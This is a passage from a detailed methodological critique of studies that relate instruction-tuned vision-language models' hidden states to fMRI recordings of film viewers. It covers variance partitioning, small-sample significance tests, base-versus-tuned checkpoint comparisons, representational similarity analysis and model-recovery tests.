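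Movie10 allows a simple check of the map's reliability, because the participants saw the test film twice. A researcher could find each voxel's best-scoring instruction separately for each showing, then count the voxels where the two match. If all 13 instructions were equally good and the noise were independent, about 7.7 per cent of voxels would match by chance. A much higher figure would show that the map is reliable for this film, and a researcher could use *Hidden Figures* to test whether it holds for another.

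### Which clips each instruction selects

Oota and colleagues also used the fitted weights to find the ten clips predicted to activate each region most, then compared the lists for different instructions. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of clips on both lists by the number on at least one. It was 0.42 in a region that responds to objects and 0.38 in regions that respond to faces, but only 0.13 in the posterior cingulate cortex and 0.04 in the angular gyrus. Two lists therefore shared about six clips in the object region and fewer than one in the angular gyrus.

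Oota and colleagues conclude that the instruction changes the meaning and context that the model represents, and that the higher regions respond to both. However, the lists would also vary more in regions that the encoding model predicts poorly, because its weights there are less reliable. Successive 18-second clips also share 92 per cent of their material, so two lists can show the same moment without sharing a clip. Fitting the encoding model twice for the same instruction, on different halves of the training films, would show how much the lists vary when the task stays the same.

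Comparing the weights themselves has similar problems. Oota and colleagues found that the weights for different tasks had little in common, but even weights for the same task were not highly correlated when the window length changed. Weights can also differ when the predictions are the same, as with rotated hidden states.

### Shared and unique variance

Variance partitioning avoids the all-or-nothing choice of a winner. The researcher fits an encoding model to instruction A, another to instruction B, and a third to both sets of hidden states together. If the joint model explains hardly more than either alone, the two sets contain much the same information about the brain's response. The shared part is

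shared = explained by A + explained by B − explained by A and B together

This equation is valid for variance, which is the square of a correlation, but not for correlations themselves. According to their formulas, the image and film studies both apply it to normalised scores, which are still correlations. Two unrelated sets of features show the problem:

| | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
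| A alone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B alone | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A and B together | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Shared part according to the formula | 0.29 | 0 |

The two feature sets are unrelated, but the formula gives them an overlap of 0.29, or 41 per cent of the joint score. This percentage is the same for any two unrelated sets with equal correlations, and dividing by the noise ceiling does not change it. The published code should show whether Oota and colleagues squared the scores before calculating the overlap.

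If they did not, their results underestimate how much the instructions differ. The film study gives the shared and unique parts as percentages of the joint score. Adding the shared part to one unique part recovers the score of that instruction alone, which can then be squared. The results are approximate, because the published percentages are averages over participants:

| Instructions in the film study, scored over the whole brain | Shared part as published | Shared part after squaring |
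|---|---|---|
| Main events; detailed description | 91 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Number of people and what they are doing; emotions | 68 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Main objects and people; step-by-step account | 47 per cent | 8 per cent |

The error would therefore have worked against Oota and colleagues' conclusion. After the scores are squared, the counting and emotion questions share well under half of the variance they explain together.

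This problem also affects the most cautious conclusion of the image study, in which Oota and colleagues found that most of the variance was shared between instructions and suggested that the models could get better at differentiating tasks. In their table for InstructBLIP, overlaps range from 0.289, between the questions about colour and food, to 0.446, between the request for a caption and "What is in this image?" Two unrelated sets of features that each had a normalised score of 0.6 would have a joint score of 0.85 and a false overlap of 0.35, near the middle of that range. The table cannot show that most of the variance is shared unless the calculation used squared scores.

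Unique variance can increase even when task structure does not. Two noisy versions of the same features often predict better together than either does alone, because combining them averages out some of the noise. The formula counts this improvement as unique variance. None of the three studies reports the baseline from paraphrases that would show how large this effect is.

Surface content explains some overlaps better than task does. In the film study, the question about how an early event influences later developments shares 79 per cent with the question about objects and people and 92 per cent with the question about main events. After squaring, these figures are 61 and 84 per cent. The clips last 1.49 seconds, so the model's answers probably describe the visible scene whichever of these questions it receives.

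The residual method is an alternative to variance partitioning. The researcher uses a linear regression to predict one set of hidden states from the other, subtracts the prediction, and fits the encoding model to what is left. *Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings* (Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods. For comparing instructions, the residual method avoids subtracting correlations, but the result depends on how well the first regression removes the shared information. If it removes too little, the remaining shared information is counted as unique.

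The problem with the formula does not affect one result in the image study. In early visual cortex, the instruction to describe the dominant colour had more unique variance than the request for a caption, and in higher visual cortex the order was reversed. The instruction with the higher score always has the larger unique part, with or without squaring, so the reversal reflects a difference in the scores themselves. It is also plausible, because early visual areas respond to simple properties such as colour. This is probably the best evidence in the three studies that instructions affect regions differently.

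The evidence is still limited. In the winner maps, the colour instruction did well in early visual areas for InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl, but only marginally for IDEFICS. Oota and colleagues write in the film study that their earlier work with images did not find such differences between regions. The colour words in the answers could also predict early visual areas on their own.

### Significance with four participants

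The image and film studies each analyse four participants. To compare models in the film study, Oota and colleagues apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the participants' average scores and mark differences with *p* ≤ 0.05 as significant. If the test uses only four averages per model, it cannot produce a *p*-value that low.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between two conditions by size and checks whether the positive or negative differences have the higher ranks. If the two conditions are equally good, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so four differences have 2⁴ = 16 equally likely combinations of signs. The two most extreme combinations are all positive and all negative, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 2/16, or 0.125, for a two-sided test and 1/16, or 0.0625, for a one-sided test. Correcting for several comparisons can only raise these values.

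The significant results must come from more than four data points, perhaps because the test counted each voxel, layer, instruction or model separately. These measurements are not independent, because thousands of neighbouring voxels share noise and the 13 instructions use the same recordings. A test that treats them as independent will produce *p*-values that are far too small. Oota and colleagues would need to state what each difference in the test represents.

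In the study of longer clips, Oota and colleagues used paired *t*-tests on the four participants instead. These can give lower *p*-values because they assume that the differences are normally distributed, which we cannot really check with four values. At 24 seconds, Qwen-2.5-Omni outscored the video-only models (*p* = 0.00024), which requires a very similar advantage in all four people. At 3 seconds, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.107). The appendix also describes a Wilcoxon test on the participants' averages, but with four people this test could not have produced either value unless it too used other data points.

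Four participants can provide good evidence if each has many hours of data. The researcher can test the difference between two instructions within each person by resampling long blocks of the test film, then report how many of the four show it. An effect that appears in all four people is more convincing than a single *p*-value from pooled voxels. But all four watched the same nature documentary, so the effect might not appear with another film.

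### The same model before and after tuning

Comparing a tuned model with its own base checkpoint removes most differences in architecture and size. Oota and colleagues did this for Qwen-2.5-VL and InternVL, using the prompt "Describe the video" each time. The tuned version scored higher at all 29 layers in both families:

| Gain in normalised score | Qwen-2.5-VL | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 to 10, average | 0.177 | 0.093 |
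| Layers 11 to 20, average | 0.156 | 0.096 |
| Layers 21 to 29, average | 0.139 | 0.110 |
| Largest gain | 0.207 at layer 1 | 0.140 at layer 1 |
| Smallest gain | 0.088 at layer 29 | 0.056 at layer 5 |

The gains are large, but a single prompt cannot show whether tuning separates tasks, because any change that improves descriptions in general would raise the score at every layer.

The largest gain in both families appears at layer 1, which is either the input level, where the vector reflects only the words of the answer, or the layer just above it. Tuning may change the word embeddings a little, but the more obvious explanation for a large gain there is that the tuned model writes different words.

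If a model built up task structure from layer to layer, its gains would be larger in deeper layers. The gain clearly shrinks with depth in Qwen-2.5-VL and grows slightly in InternVL, though the InternVL trend has a *p*-value of 0.07. Oota and colleagues conclude that the location of the gain depends on the model family. That is a fair reading of the two curves, but it leaves little support for a general account of where tuning creates task structure.

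The image study makes this comparison with two prompts. InstructBLIP outscored BLIP-2 by a larger margin on the question about interactions between animate and inanimate things than on the request for a caption. According to Oota and colleagues, BLIP-2's answers resemble captions whatever the instruction. Tuning therefore helped more on the prompt that the base model answered worse. The larger gain could reflect task structure or simply better answers. The comparison also treats the visual cortex as a whole, so it does not show whether tuning changed which regions the representations from each instruction predict.

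Giving both checkpoints the same prepared description would separate these explanations. If the tuned model's advantage at layer 1 then disappears, it came from the models' own answers. Any advantage that remains in deeper layers must come from how the two checkpoints process the instruction, the picture and the words.

### Whether the base models are really untuned

The comparison also requires a base checkpoint without instruction tuning. In their film study, Oota and colleagues call theirs "Qwen-2.5-VL-7B" and "InternVL-8B" and describe them as pretrained, but do not give the developers' exact identifiers. In the InternVL3 family, which the study cites, the plain name appears to belong to the fully tuned model, and the untuned checkpoint has "Pretrained" added to its name. If the study used the plainly named version, its "before" model had already had at least as much tuning as its "after"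 model.

The film study also classes Qwen-2.5-Omni as an "ICL" model, although its developers released it as an assistant that responds to spoken and written requests. Oota and colleagues use it as the main model in the study of longer clips, where they give it four narrative instructions and treat the resulting representations as task-specific. Prompts raised its score by up to 0.226, about twice the gain the film study reports for the tuned Qwen-2.5-VL, although the clips were longer. If Qwen-2.5-Omni is instruction-tuned, part of the 9 per cent gain comes from comparing one tuned model with another.

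The exact identifiers and the developers' account of each training stage would settle the question. A researcher can also give each checkpoint all 13 instructions for a sample of clips and count the answers that address the instruction. A supposed base checkpoint that follows instructions as well as the tuned version is a poor baseline.

### Conflicting evidence from text-only models

Text-only language models are simpler to compare because researchers can give both checkpoints the same text that the participants read or heard. Neither checkpoint has to write an answer, so neither can score higher by writing a better one.

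Aw and colleagues (2023) reported a benefit from instruction tuning, but Gao and colleagues (2025) found no clear benefit when they compared base and tuned models of several sizes with eye movements and fMRI recordings from people reading. Larger models matched the human data better, while instruction tuning made little difference.

Aw and colleagues used shuffled splits, which is a reason to give their results less weight. The conflict also fits the pattern in the multimodal studies. The benefit of tuning is large when each model writes its own answer and uncertain when both models process the same text. Differences in recordings and models could also explain this, so it is only weak evidence that the answers explain the multimodal gains.

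Neither text-only result establishes whether tuning reorganises a model's representations by task, because tuning could do this without changing the model's average score, and could also raise that score without reorganising them.

### A comparison that isolates the effect of tuning

A better test measures whether tuning increases the differences between instructions in the regions where they should appear. It needs two instructions, two regions and both checkpoints. Let *S*(*A*, *P*) be the score of instruction *A* in region *P*. The regional difference between instructions *A* and *B* is

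*D* = [*S*(*A*, *P*) − *S*(*B*, *P*)] − [*S*(*A*, *Q*) − *S*(*B*, *Q*)]

This value is positive if instruction *A* has a greater advantage over *B* in region *P* than in region *Q*. The effect of tuning is then

*E* = *D* after tuning − *D* before tuning

The image study suggests a suitable example. Let *A* be the colour instruction, *B* the request for a caption, *P* early visual cortex and *Q* higher visual cortex. The invented scores below start from a base checkpoint that scores 0.40 in all four cases:

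| What tuning does | Colour, early | Caption, early | Colour, higher | Caption, higher | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves all representations equally | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Improves captions more, in both regions | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Improves higher visual cortex more, for both instructions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Improves each instruction more in the region that suits it | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

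The published gains are not enough to tell these cases apart, because they average over instructions, use a single prompt, or cover the visual cortex as a whole. The colour result for InstructBLIP gives a positive *D* after tuning, but the image study does not report the corresponding difference for BLIP-2, so the difference may have existed before tuning.

If tuning multiplied every score by 1.2, a difference of 0.10 before tuning would grow to 0.12 even though the pattern of scores stayed the same. The most convincing result is therefore a reversal, in which *A* scores better in one region and *B* in the other only after tuning. Choosing the instructions, regions and layer in advance guards against selecting a chance result, because 13 instructions and a dozen regions give thousands of possible values of *E*, some of which will be large by chance. Repeating the calculation with paraphrases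 in place of *A* and *B* shows how much of *E* a change of wording can produce. Giving both checkpoints the same answer text removes differences in what they write.

The film study could provide a first estimate without new brain recordings. Oota and colleagues already ran all 13 instructions through the supposed base version of Qwen-2.5-VL for their similarity analysis. Once that model's identity is confirmed, the main remaining steps are to extract its hidden states for any clips the analysis did not cover, fit the encoding models, and calculate *E* separately for each of the four participants.

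## Testing task structure with representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) directly compares the hidden states that a model produces under different instructions, which encoding scores compare only indirectly. It can show which instructions produce similar hidden states, and whether those instructions share a task or only their wording. It can also detect a constant signal that an instruction adds to the hidden states for every clip, which separately fitted encoding models discard. Oota and colleagues applied RSA to two checkpoints of Qwen-2.5-VL in the film study, and their claim that tuning organises hidden states by task depends largely on the result.

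### A worked example with four instructions

Four of the eight crossed instructions are about people. Count A and Emotion A both begin "Look at the people in this picture and say". Count B and Emotion B both refer to "the human group in view", Count B to its size and Emotion B to its mood. Suppose a researcher gives a model these four instructions with the same photographs.

At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the hidden states for each instruction over all the photographs and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of averages. With invented numbers, the similarity table might look like this:

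| | Count A | Count B | Emotion A | Emotion B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count A | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Count B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Emotion A | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Emotion B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |

The diagonal compares each instruction with itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. RSA therefore uses only the upper triangle, which here contains six numbers. Each hypothesis needs a table too. The simplest kind has a 1 for pairs that should be similar and a 0 for all others:

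| Pair | Model | Same task | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count A, Count B | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Count A, Emotion A | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| Count A, Emotion B | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Count B, Emotion A | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Count B, Emotion B | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Emotion A, Emotion B | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |

The model's column correlates at 0.89 with the task column and at −0.11 with the wording column, so the model seems to organise its hidden states by task.

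The standard significance test gives a *p*-value of 0.016 for the correlation of 0.89, but it assumes that the six pairs are independent. Each instruction belongs to three pairs, so if the model processes Emotion B incorrectly, three similarities change together. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, which compares brain activity with people's similarity judgements, avoids this assumption by using the Mantel test, which shuffles the item labels, here 10,000 times.

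In the example, the researcher keeps the model's table fixed, reorders the four names in the task table and recomputes the correlation. Swapping Count B and Emotion A turns the task table into the wording table, so the correlation falls from 0.89 to −0.11. The *p*-value is the share of all possible orders, including the original, that give a correlation at least as high as the original correlation.

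The four names can be ordered in 24 ways. Eight orders give the same correlation, 0.89, because swapping Count A with Count B, for example, changes nothing. Another eight give −0.11, and the last eight give −0.78. The *p*-value is therefore 8/24, or 0.33, despite the high correlation. No result from these four instructions could be significant, so a real test needs more instructions.

### Similarity to the wording before and after tuning

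The film study's 13 instructions form 78 pairs. Oota and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same videos with each instruction and built a similarity table for each of the 29 layers. They also built tables from the text of the instructions using two text encoders, MiniLM and MPNet, and these two tables had a correlation of 0.94. MiniLM's similarity scores for pairs of instructions ranged from 0.15 to 0.85.

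The hidden states of the base checkpoint followed the instruction table closely, and those of the tuned model hardly did:

| Layer | Base checkpoint | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.077 |
| 14 | 0.680 | 0.130 |
| 25 | 0.777 | 0.143 |

The tuned model's highest correlation was 0.183, at layer 28. None of its 29 correlations was significant after correction for the number of layers. Oota and colleagues describe the base checkpoint's correlation of 0.777 as 4.2 times as strong, which is its ratio to this maximum. Its ratio to 0.143 is 5.4.

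Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap. The published Mantel results imply that the correlations for shuffled tables had a standard deviation of about 0.12, and the base checkpoint's values are several times that.

The direction of the change with depth is less clear. The tuned model's average correlation with the instruction table rises from 0.066 in the first ten layers to 0.126 in the next ten and 0.149 in the late layers, so if anything, the deeper layers follow the table more closely. Oota and colleagues, however, write that the model's hidden states separate from the wording with depth.

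This analysis correlates a table from the model with one from a text encoder, and uses no brain data. Oota and colleagues connect the correlations to the brain through a separate finding, the tuned model's higher encoding scores. But tuning may have changed the correlations and raised the encoding scores without the two effects being related.

If organisation by task explained the better scores, the gain from tuning should be largest in the layers where that organisation is strongest. In Qwen-2.5-VL, the gain shrinks with depth, but the film study reports that organisation by task increases with depth. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because other changes could hide one. Repeating the analysis on InternVL, whose gain grows slightly with depth, would provide a second case.

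### The evidence for organisation by task

A weak link to wording leaves open what the hidden states do follow. To find out, Oota and colleagues grouped the 13 instructions by the similarity of their hidden states and compared the resulting clusters with two other groupings, one by functional category and one by the similarity of the instructions. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. It counts the pairs of items that both groupings put together:

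index = (shared pairs − expected pairs) / (maximum − expected pairs)

The expected number is what chance would produce. The maximum is the average number of within-group pairs in the two groupings.

In the worked example, clustering would put the two counting instructions in one group and the two emotion instructions in the other. These clusters share two pairs with the grouping by task. Each grouping has two within-group pairs out of six, so we would expect 2 × 2 / 6 = 0.67 shared pairs by chance, and the index is (2 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67) = 1. The clusters share no pairs with the grouping by wording, so the index for that grouping is (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67) = −0.5.

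For the tuned model in the film study, the results were as follows:

| Layer | Functional categories | Instruction similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.003 | −0.132 | 0.129 |
| 14 | 0.010 | −0.132 | 0.142 |
| 25 | 0.042 | −0.132 | 0.174 |

Oota and colleagues interpret the difference as strong functional alignment that increases with depth. However, the clusters' agreement with the functional categories is close to chance at all three layers. At least three quarters of each difference arises because the clusters agree with the other grouping less than chance would predict, which does not show that they match the functional categories.

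The index values are easier to judge as counts of instruction pairs. Suppose each grouping had one group of four and three groups of three, giving 15 within-group pairs. By chance, the two groupings would share 15 × 15 / 78 = 2.9 of these pairs. An index of 0.042 corresponds to 3.4 shared pairs, and −0.132 to 1.3. Real counts are whole numbers, so the actual group sizes must differ, but the scale is about right. The best evidence for organisation by task is roughly half a pair more than chance.

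Two details of the results need checking. The index for instruction similarity is the same to three decimal places at every layer, although the clusters must have changed for the other index to vary. This is possible but a surprising coincidence. The difference of 0.423 given in the text also matches none of the three layers.

For the base checkpoint, Oota and colleagues report only the differences (−0.442, −0.291 and −0.349), which are not enough to tell whether tuning brought the clusters closer to the functional categories. For example, if the base checkpoint's index for instruction similarity was 0.45 at layer 5, its index for the functional categories was 0.008, slightly higher than the tuned model's.

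The index also depends on how the instructions are categorised. For the similarity analysis, Oota and colleagues describe perceptual, reasoning, temporal-causal and descriptive instructions. For the brain maps, they use five categories and move the question about how an early event influences later ones from temporal-causal to cognitive reasoning. With so few instructions, moving one can change the index by more than the effect itself. Independent judges could sort the instructions into categories before anyone extracts hidden states.

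Oota and colleagues also give an illustrative two-dimensional plot of the instructions, and point out that the requests to describe and to caption a video lie far apart despite their similar meaning. But both requests belong to the descriptive category, so their separation counts against organisation by task as much as against organisation by wording. They also interpret the silhouette score, which reflects how compact the clusters are, as evidence that the tuned model preserves semantic structure. That interpretation fits poorly with a complete separation from surface content.

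### Other explanations for the weak link to wording

MiniLM and MPNet were trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so they would probably rate Count A and Count B as related although the two share few words. The instruction table therefore mixes wording, topic and task. The base checkpoint's high correlation with the table may partly reflect task structure, and the tuned model's low correlation may partly be evidence against task structure. A table of shared words would measure wording better.

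The base checkpoint may also echo the prompt. A model without instruction tuning often continues a text instead of answering it, for instance by repeating the question or adding similar ones. If the base checkpoint repeats the instruction, the instruction's words become part of the averaged vector. The correlation of 0.69 at layer 5 fits this explanation, because early layers depend heavily on which words the output contains. Comparing the base checkpoint's answers with the instructions would show whether it echoes them.

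Tuning may have weakened the link because the tuned model describes the same scene whatever the question. For the sample clip from *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Qwen-2.5-VL mentioned two people talking in a bar or restaurant whether asked for the main events, a detailed description, the number of people, a step-by-step account or anything unusual. If most answers are that similar, small differences in phrasing determine which pairs are most alike, and those differences may have little to do with the question's wording or the task.

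Answer length affects the table too. In the sample, the caption has 19 words and the account of the main events has 80. Averages over long answers vary less, so two long answers tend to have more similar vectors than a long answer and a short one.

Finally, a low correlation can result from an unreliable table. Oota and colleagues note that the tuned model's similarities are relatively uniform in the early layers. When all pairs are almost equally similar, noise strongly affects their order and lowers the correlation with any hypothesis. A researcher can check this by building the table twice, from separate halves of the clips. If the two versions barely correlate, neither can correlate strongly with a hypothesis.

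Thirteen instructions also provide little statistical power. Correlations under shuffling have a standard deviation of 0.12, so a correlation must reach about 0.23 to be significant in a two-sided test of a single layer, and more after correction for 29 layers. The tuned model could have a real but modest correlation with the instruction table that this test would usually miss. The results strongly support a large drop from the base checkpoint, but they don't establish that the tuned model has no link to the table.

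### Fitting competing tables together

Instead of testing each hypothesis alone, a researcher can fit all of them to the model's similarities in one regression. For instructions *i* and *j*, the equation is

similarity(*i*, *j*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ task(*i*, *j*) + *b*₂ topic(*i*, *j*) + *b*₃ wording(*i*, *j*) + *b*₄ answer text(*i*, *j*) + *b*₅ answer length(*i*, *j*) + error

The task, topic and wording tables contain ones and zeros. The answer-text table contains the similarity between the two answers to each picture, measured with a separate text encoder and averaged over pictures. The length table can use the negative difference in the number of tokens, so that higher values mean more similar lengths. Each weight measures what its table contributes when the others stay fixed.

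The eight crossed instructions about counting and emotion suit this analysis. Across their 28 pairs, the task, topic and wording tables have correlations of only −0.17 with each other, so the regression can separate them. Answer text is harder to separate from task. Suppose that the task and answer-text tables have a correlation of 0.8 and that, for simplicity, the regression contains only these two:

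| | Correlation with task | Correlation with answer text | Weight of task | Weight of answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Almost all of model 1's correlation of 0.50 with the task table disappears once the regression includes the answers, so the correlation is not good evidence that the model organises its representations by task. The regression leads to the opposite conclusion for model 2, although its correlations differ from model 1's by only 0.10. With 28 pairs, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the regression cannot reliably distinguish the two models.

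Giving the model the same prepared description after every instruction avoids the problem, because the answer's text and length then don't vary with the instruction.

Free shuffling breaks up task, topic and wording together, so it tests whether the table has any structure. To test the task alone, the researcher swaps the labels "count" and "emotion" only between instructions that share a topic and a wording. The eight instructions contain four such pairs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations of swaps. Swapping all four pairs leaves the task table unchanged, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 2/16, or 0.125. Using four wordings instead of two would give 16 instructions and eight such pairs, lowering the minimum to 2/256, or 0.008.

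### Building a table from brain activity

The same method can compare the model's table with one from the brain, but this requires recordings of people performing several tasks. Movie10's viewers had no instructions, so a table of their brain activity by instruction would show every pair as identical.

If people are recorded watching the same clips under several tasks, the researcher can average a region's activity for each task and compute the distance between every two tasks. Two tasks yield only one distance, while four yield six. Four tasks can be ordered in 24 ways, so a permutation test cannot give a *p*-value below 1/24, or about 0.04, even if the table has no repeated values. Six tasks allow 720 orders, but recording them would take three hours per person at the 30 minutes per task that Çukur and colleagues used.

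*Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* compares the neural distances between the same pairs of categories during two tasks, one using broad categories and the other more specific ones. A researcher could compute how the distances in a model's hidden states change between two instructions and compare that with the change in the neural data.

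Noise makes brain distances too large. Even if a region responds identically to two tasks, the recorded patterns will differ a little, and an ordinary squared distance counts any difference as positive. Cross-validated distances remove this bias by multiplying differences from separate parts of the data:

distance = mean over voxels of (difference in part 1 × difference in part 2)

Suppose a voxel responds equally to counting and judging emotions. Noise might produce a difference of 0.3 in the first part of the data and −0.2 in the second, giving a product of −0.06. Another such voxel might give a positive product, and over many voxels the products average about zero. A true difference has the same sign in both parts, so its products average above zero. The study of visual categories uses a version of this method that randomly divides the trials for each condition into five subsets and repeats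 the division 20 times.

The two parts should come from separate scanning runs, because slow fluctuations within a run affect neighbouring measurements in similar ways. If all the counting trials were in one run and all the emotion trials in another, the distance between the tasks would partly measure the difference between the runs.

### High scores between systems that use different features

Even when the tables are reliable, a high RSA score doesn't establish that two systems work the same way. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of systems that they knew to be different and showed that RSA could still give them high scores.

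Their simplest simulation uses points on a plane. One system represents how far apart two points are, and the other represents only the angle between them as seen from the origin. In one dataset, the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart in both distance and angle, so the two systems produce very similar tables. In another dataset, the clusters lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8). Their centres are still 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, and the correlation between the tables is low. Neither system has changed, so the high score in the first dataset came from the choice of points.

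In the next simulation, Dujmović and colleagues trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories, and others on copies with a single added pixel whose position revealed the category. The others classified the images perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects. When the distances between pixel positions matched the first network's distances between categories, the RSA score between the pixel-trained networks and the first network was about as high as between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances.

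Dujmović and colleagues also applied the method to brain data. They added small patches to 3,200 images that other researchers had shown to macaques, and positioned the patches so that the distances between them matched the distances between the animals' responses in inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual region. Networks that relied entirely on the patches matched the brain recordings as closely as networks trained on natural images did.

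A confound can match the brain's table even when no brain data were used to design it. Dujmović and colleagues showed this by placing the pixels according to the hierarchy of the categories alone, with pixels for animate things close together and those for faces closer still. The resulting networks matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, whereas networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Colour or texture could have the same effect in a real dataset if it follows the hierarchy. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations do not show whether such confounds explain any published result.

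In the instruction studies, the vocabulary of the answers could confound the comparison, as pixels can. Questions about emotions and motives both lead to answers about people, while questions about colour and place lead to answers about surroundings. If a model groups its answers by vocabulary, its similarity table would put emotion close to motive and far from colour. A viewer's brain might produce the same table because questions about emotions and motives both draw the eyes to faces. The two tables would then match well even if the model and the brain solved the tasks in unrelated ways.

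Some researchers hold that a system's representation is its table of similarities, so two systems with the same table represent things alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues respond that the tables depend on the stimuli, so two systems that match on one set may not match on another. Even if we accept the definition, it doesn't settle whether a model organises its representations by task, because that hypothesis is about why the hidden states for two instructions are similar.

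### Controlled materials and inference across instructions

Cross-validation cannot remove this type of confound, because it is present in every part of the data. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* therefore calls for experiments that alter the images to remove confounds. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* uses a well-controlled set of 256 stimuli that vary in contrast, colour, spatial frequency and orientation. The tables for these four features have correlations of only about −0.01 with each other, so a match between brain activity and the colour table cannot come from contrast. Crossed instructions apply the same principle to language, and the pictures should be controlled in the same way. For example, each emotion should appear with both small and large groups of people, so that the answers to the counting question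 do not predict the answers to the emotion question.

A result should also hold for instructions that the researcher did not happen to choose. A Mantel test cannot establish this, because it tests only whether two tables are related for the instructions at hand. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, treat the items as a sample from a larger population and estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing ones. For the film study, the researcher would proceed as follows:

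1. Draw 13 instructions at random from the original 13, allowing repeats. On average, a draw contains between eight and nine different instructions.
2. Rebuild the tables for the base checkpoint, the tuned model and the instructions from this draw, leaving out any entry that compares an instruction with its own copy.
3. Compute the correlation with the instruction table for both checkpoints, and the difference between them.
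4. Repeat this several thousand times and report how much the results vary.

If the comparison includes brain recordings, the participants are a sample too. Schütt and colleagues show that naively resampling participants and items together counts the measurement noise three times, which makes the test too conservative, and they provide a correction.

Schütt and colleagues' method also covers models with adjustable weights, such as the regression on competing tables. The researcher fits the weights on some instructions and tests them on others, which requires at least six instructions so that each half contains three. Schütt and colleagues use three sets for 12 to 23 instructions, so the film study's 13 would provide only six to ten pairs in each test set. With 40 instructions, five sets of eight would provide 28 pairs each. The extra instructions need no new brain recordings if the analysis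 involves only the model.

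## Why a high score does not identify the model's internal organisation

Suppose a researcher has dealt with the problems described so far. The test film is separate from the training films, the instructions are crossed, the answer text is the same for every instruction, and the emotion instruction still scores best in a region that responds to emotion. The score then shows that the hidden states contain information from which a linear regression can predict the region's activity. But the hidden states of models with very different internal organisation can contain that information.

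### Recovering a known model from simulated data

Researchers can test how much they can infer from a score by applying the method to data from a known source. In a model-recovery test, they generate artificial data from one model, analyse them like real data, and check whether that model gets the highest score.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran this test on 20 vision networks. They used 4.5 million judgements from people who saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. For each network, they fitted a linear transformation of its representations to predict these choices. They then used the fitted network to simulate new choices, adding enough randomness to match human disagreement (a person's choice agrees with the majority of other people only 67.8 per cent of the time). Finally, they fitted all 20 networks to the simulated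 choices from scratch and compared the networks' predictions for new images.

Guessing would identify the right network 5 per cent of the time. The actual rates were as follows:

| Simulated choices used for fitting | Candidate networks | Right network scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand | 20 | Below 20 per cent |
| 100,000 | 20 | Below 50 per cent |
| 4.2 million | 20 | Below 80 per cent |
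| 4.2 million | 30 | About 70 per cent |

With 30 candidates, the best-scoring network shared the source network's type of training objective in only 73.7 per cent of simulations, although there were just three types. The errors were systematic, with one version of CLIP repeatedly scoring highest on data from other networks. Giving every network the same number of features did not help.

Avitan and Golan trace the errors mainly to the fitted transformation. Networks whose representations had to change a lot to match human choices were hard to identify correctly, because the change removed much of what set them apart. Less flexible transformations made the networks easier to tell apart but predicted the real choices less well. A researcher who picks the analysis with the highest scores may therefore pick the one that is worst at distinguishing models.

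These rates apply to choices between three pictures, and Avitan and Golan stress that they do not show how serious the problem is for brain recordings, which contain many continuous signals. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested a case closer to brain recordings. They replaced recordings of neurons with the activity of 3,000 units from a known network, then used ridge regression to predict that activity from six candidate networks. The conditions were ideal, since the data contained no noise and the right architecture was always among the candidates.

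The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but not for several layers of three networks. Activity from ResNet18, which processes an image in a single forward pass, sometimes best matched CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back. A neuroscientist with these data would have wrongly concluded that the system has feedback. In a broader comparison of 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, the two families did not differ significantly in how well they predicted some layers.

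The candidates' scores differed even less on real recordings from macaques. Outside the primary visual cortex, the scores of very different networks had a standard deviation below 0.03. AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted the macaque recordings at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet trained from a different random start. This leaves little room for a better model to score noticeably higher.

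Han and colleagues also offer a more optimistic reading. The correct architecture usually scored highest, deeper layers were easier to identify than early ones, and photographs made identification easier than textures and noise did. The instruction studies use natural material, which should also make identification easier. But they compare hidden states from the same network under different instructions, and these are probably much more alike than a convolutional network and a transformer.

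A recovery test could show how far to trust a map of winning instructions, without any new recordings:

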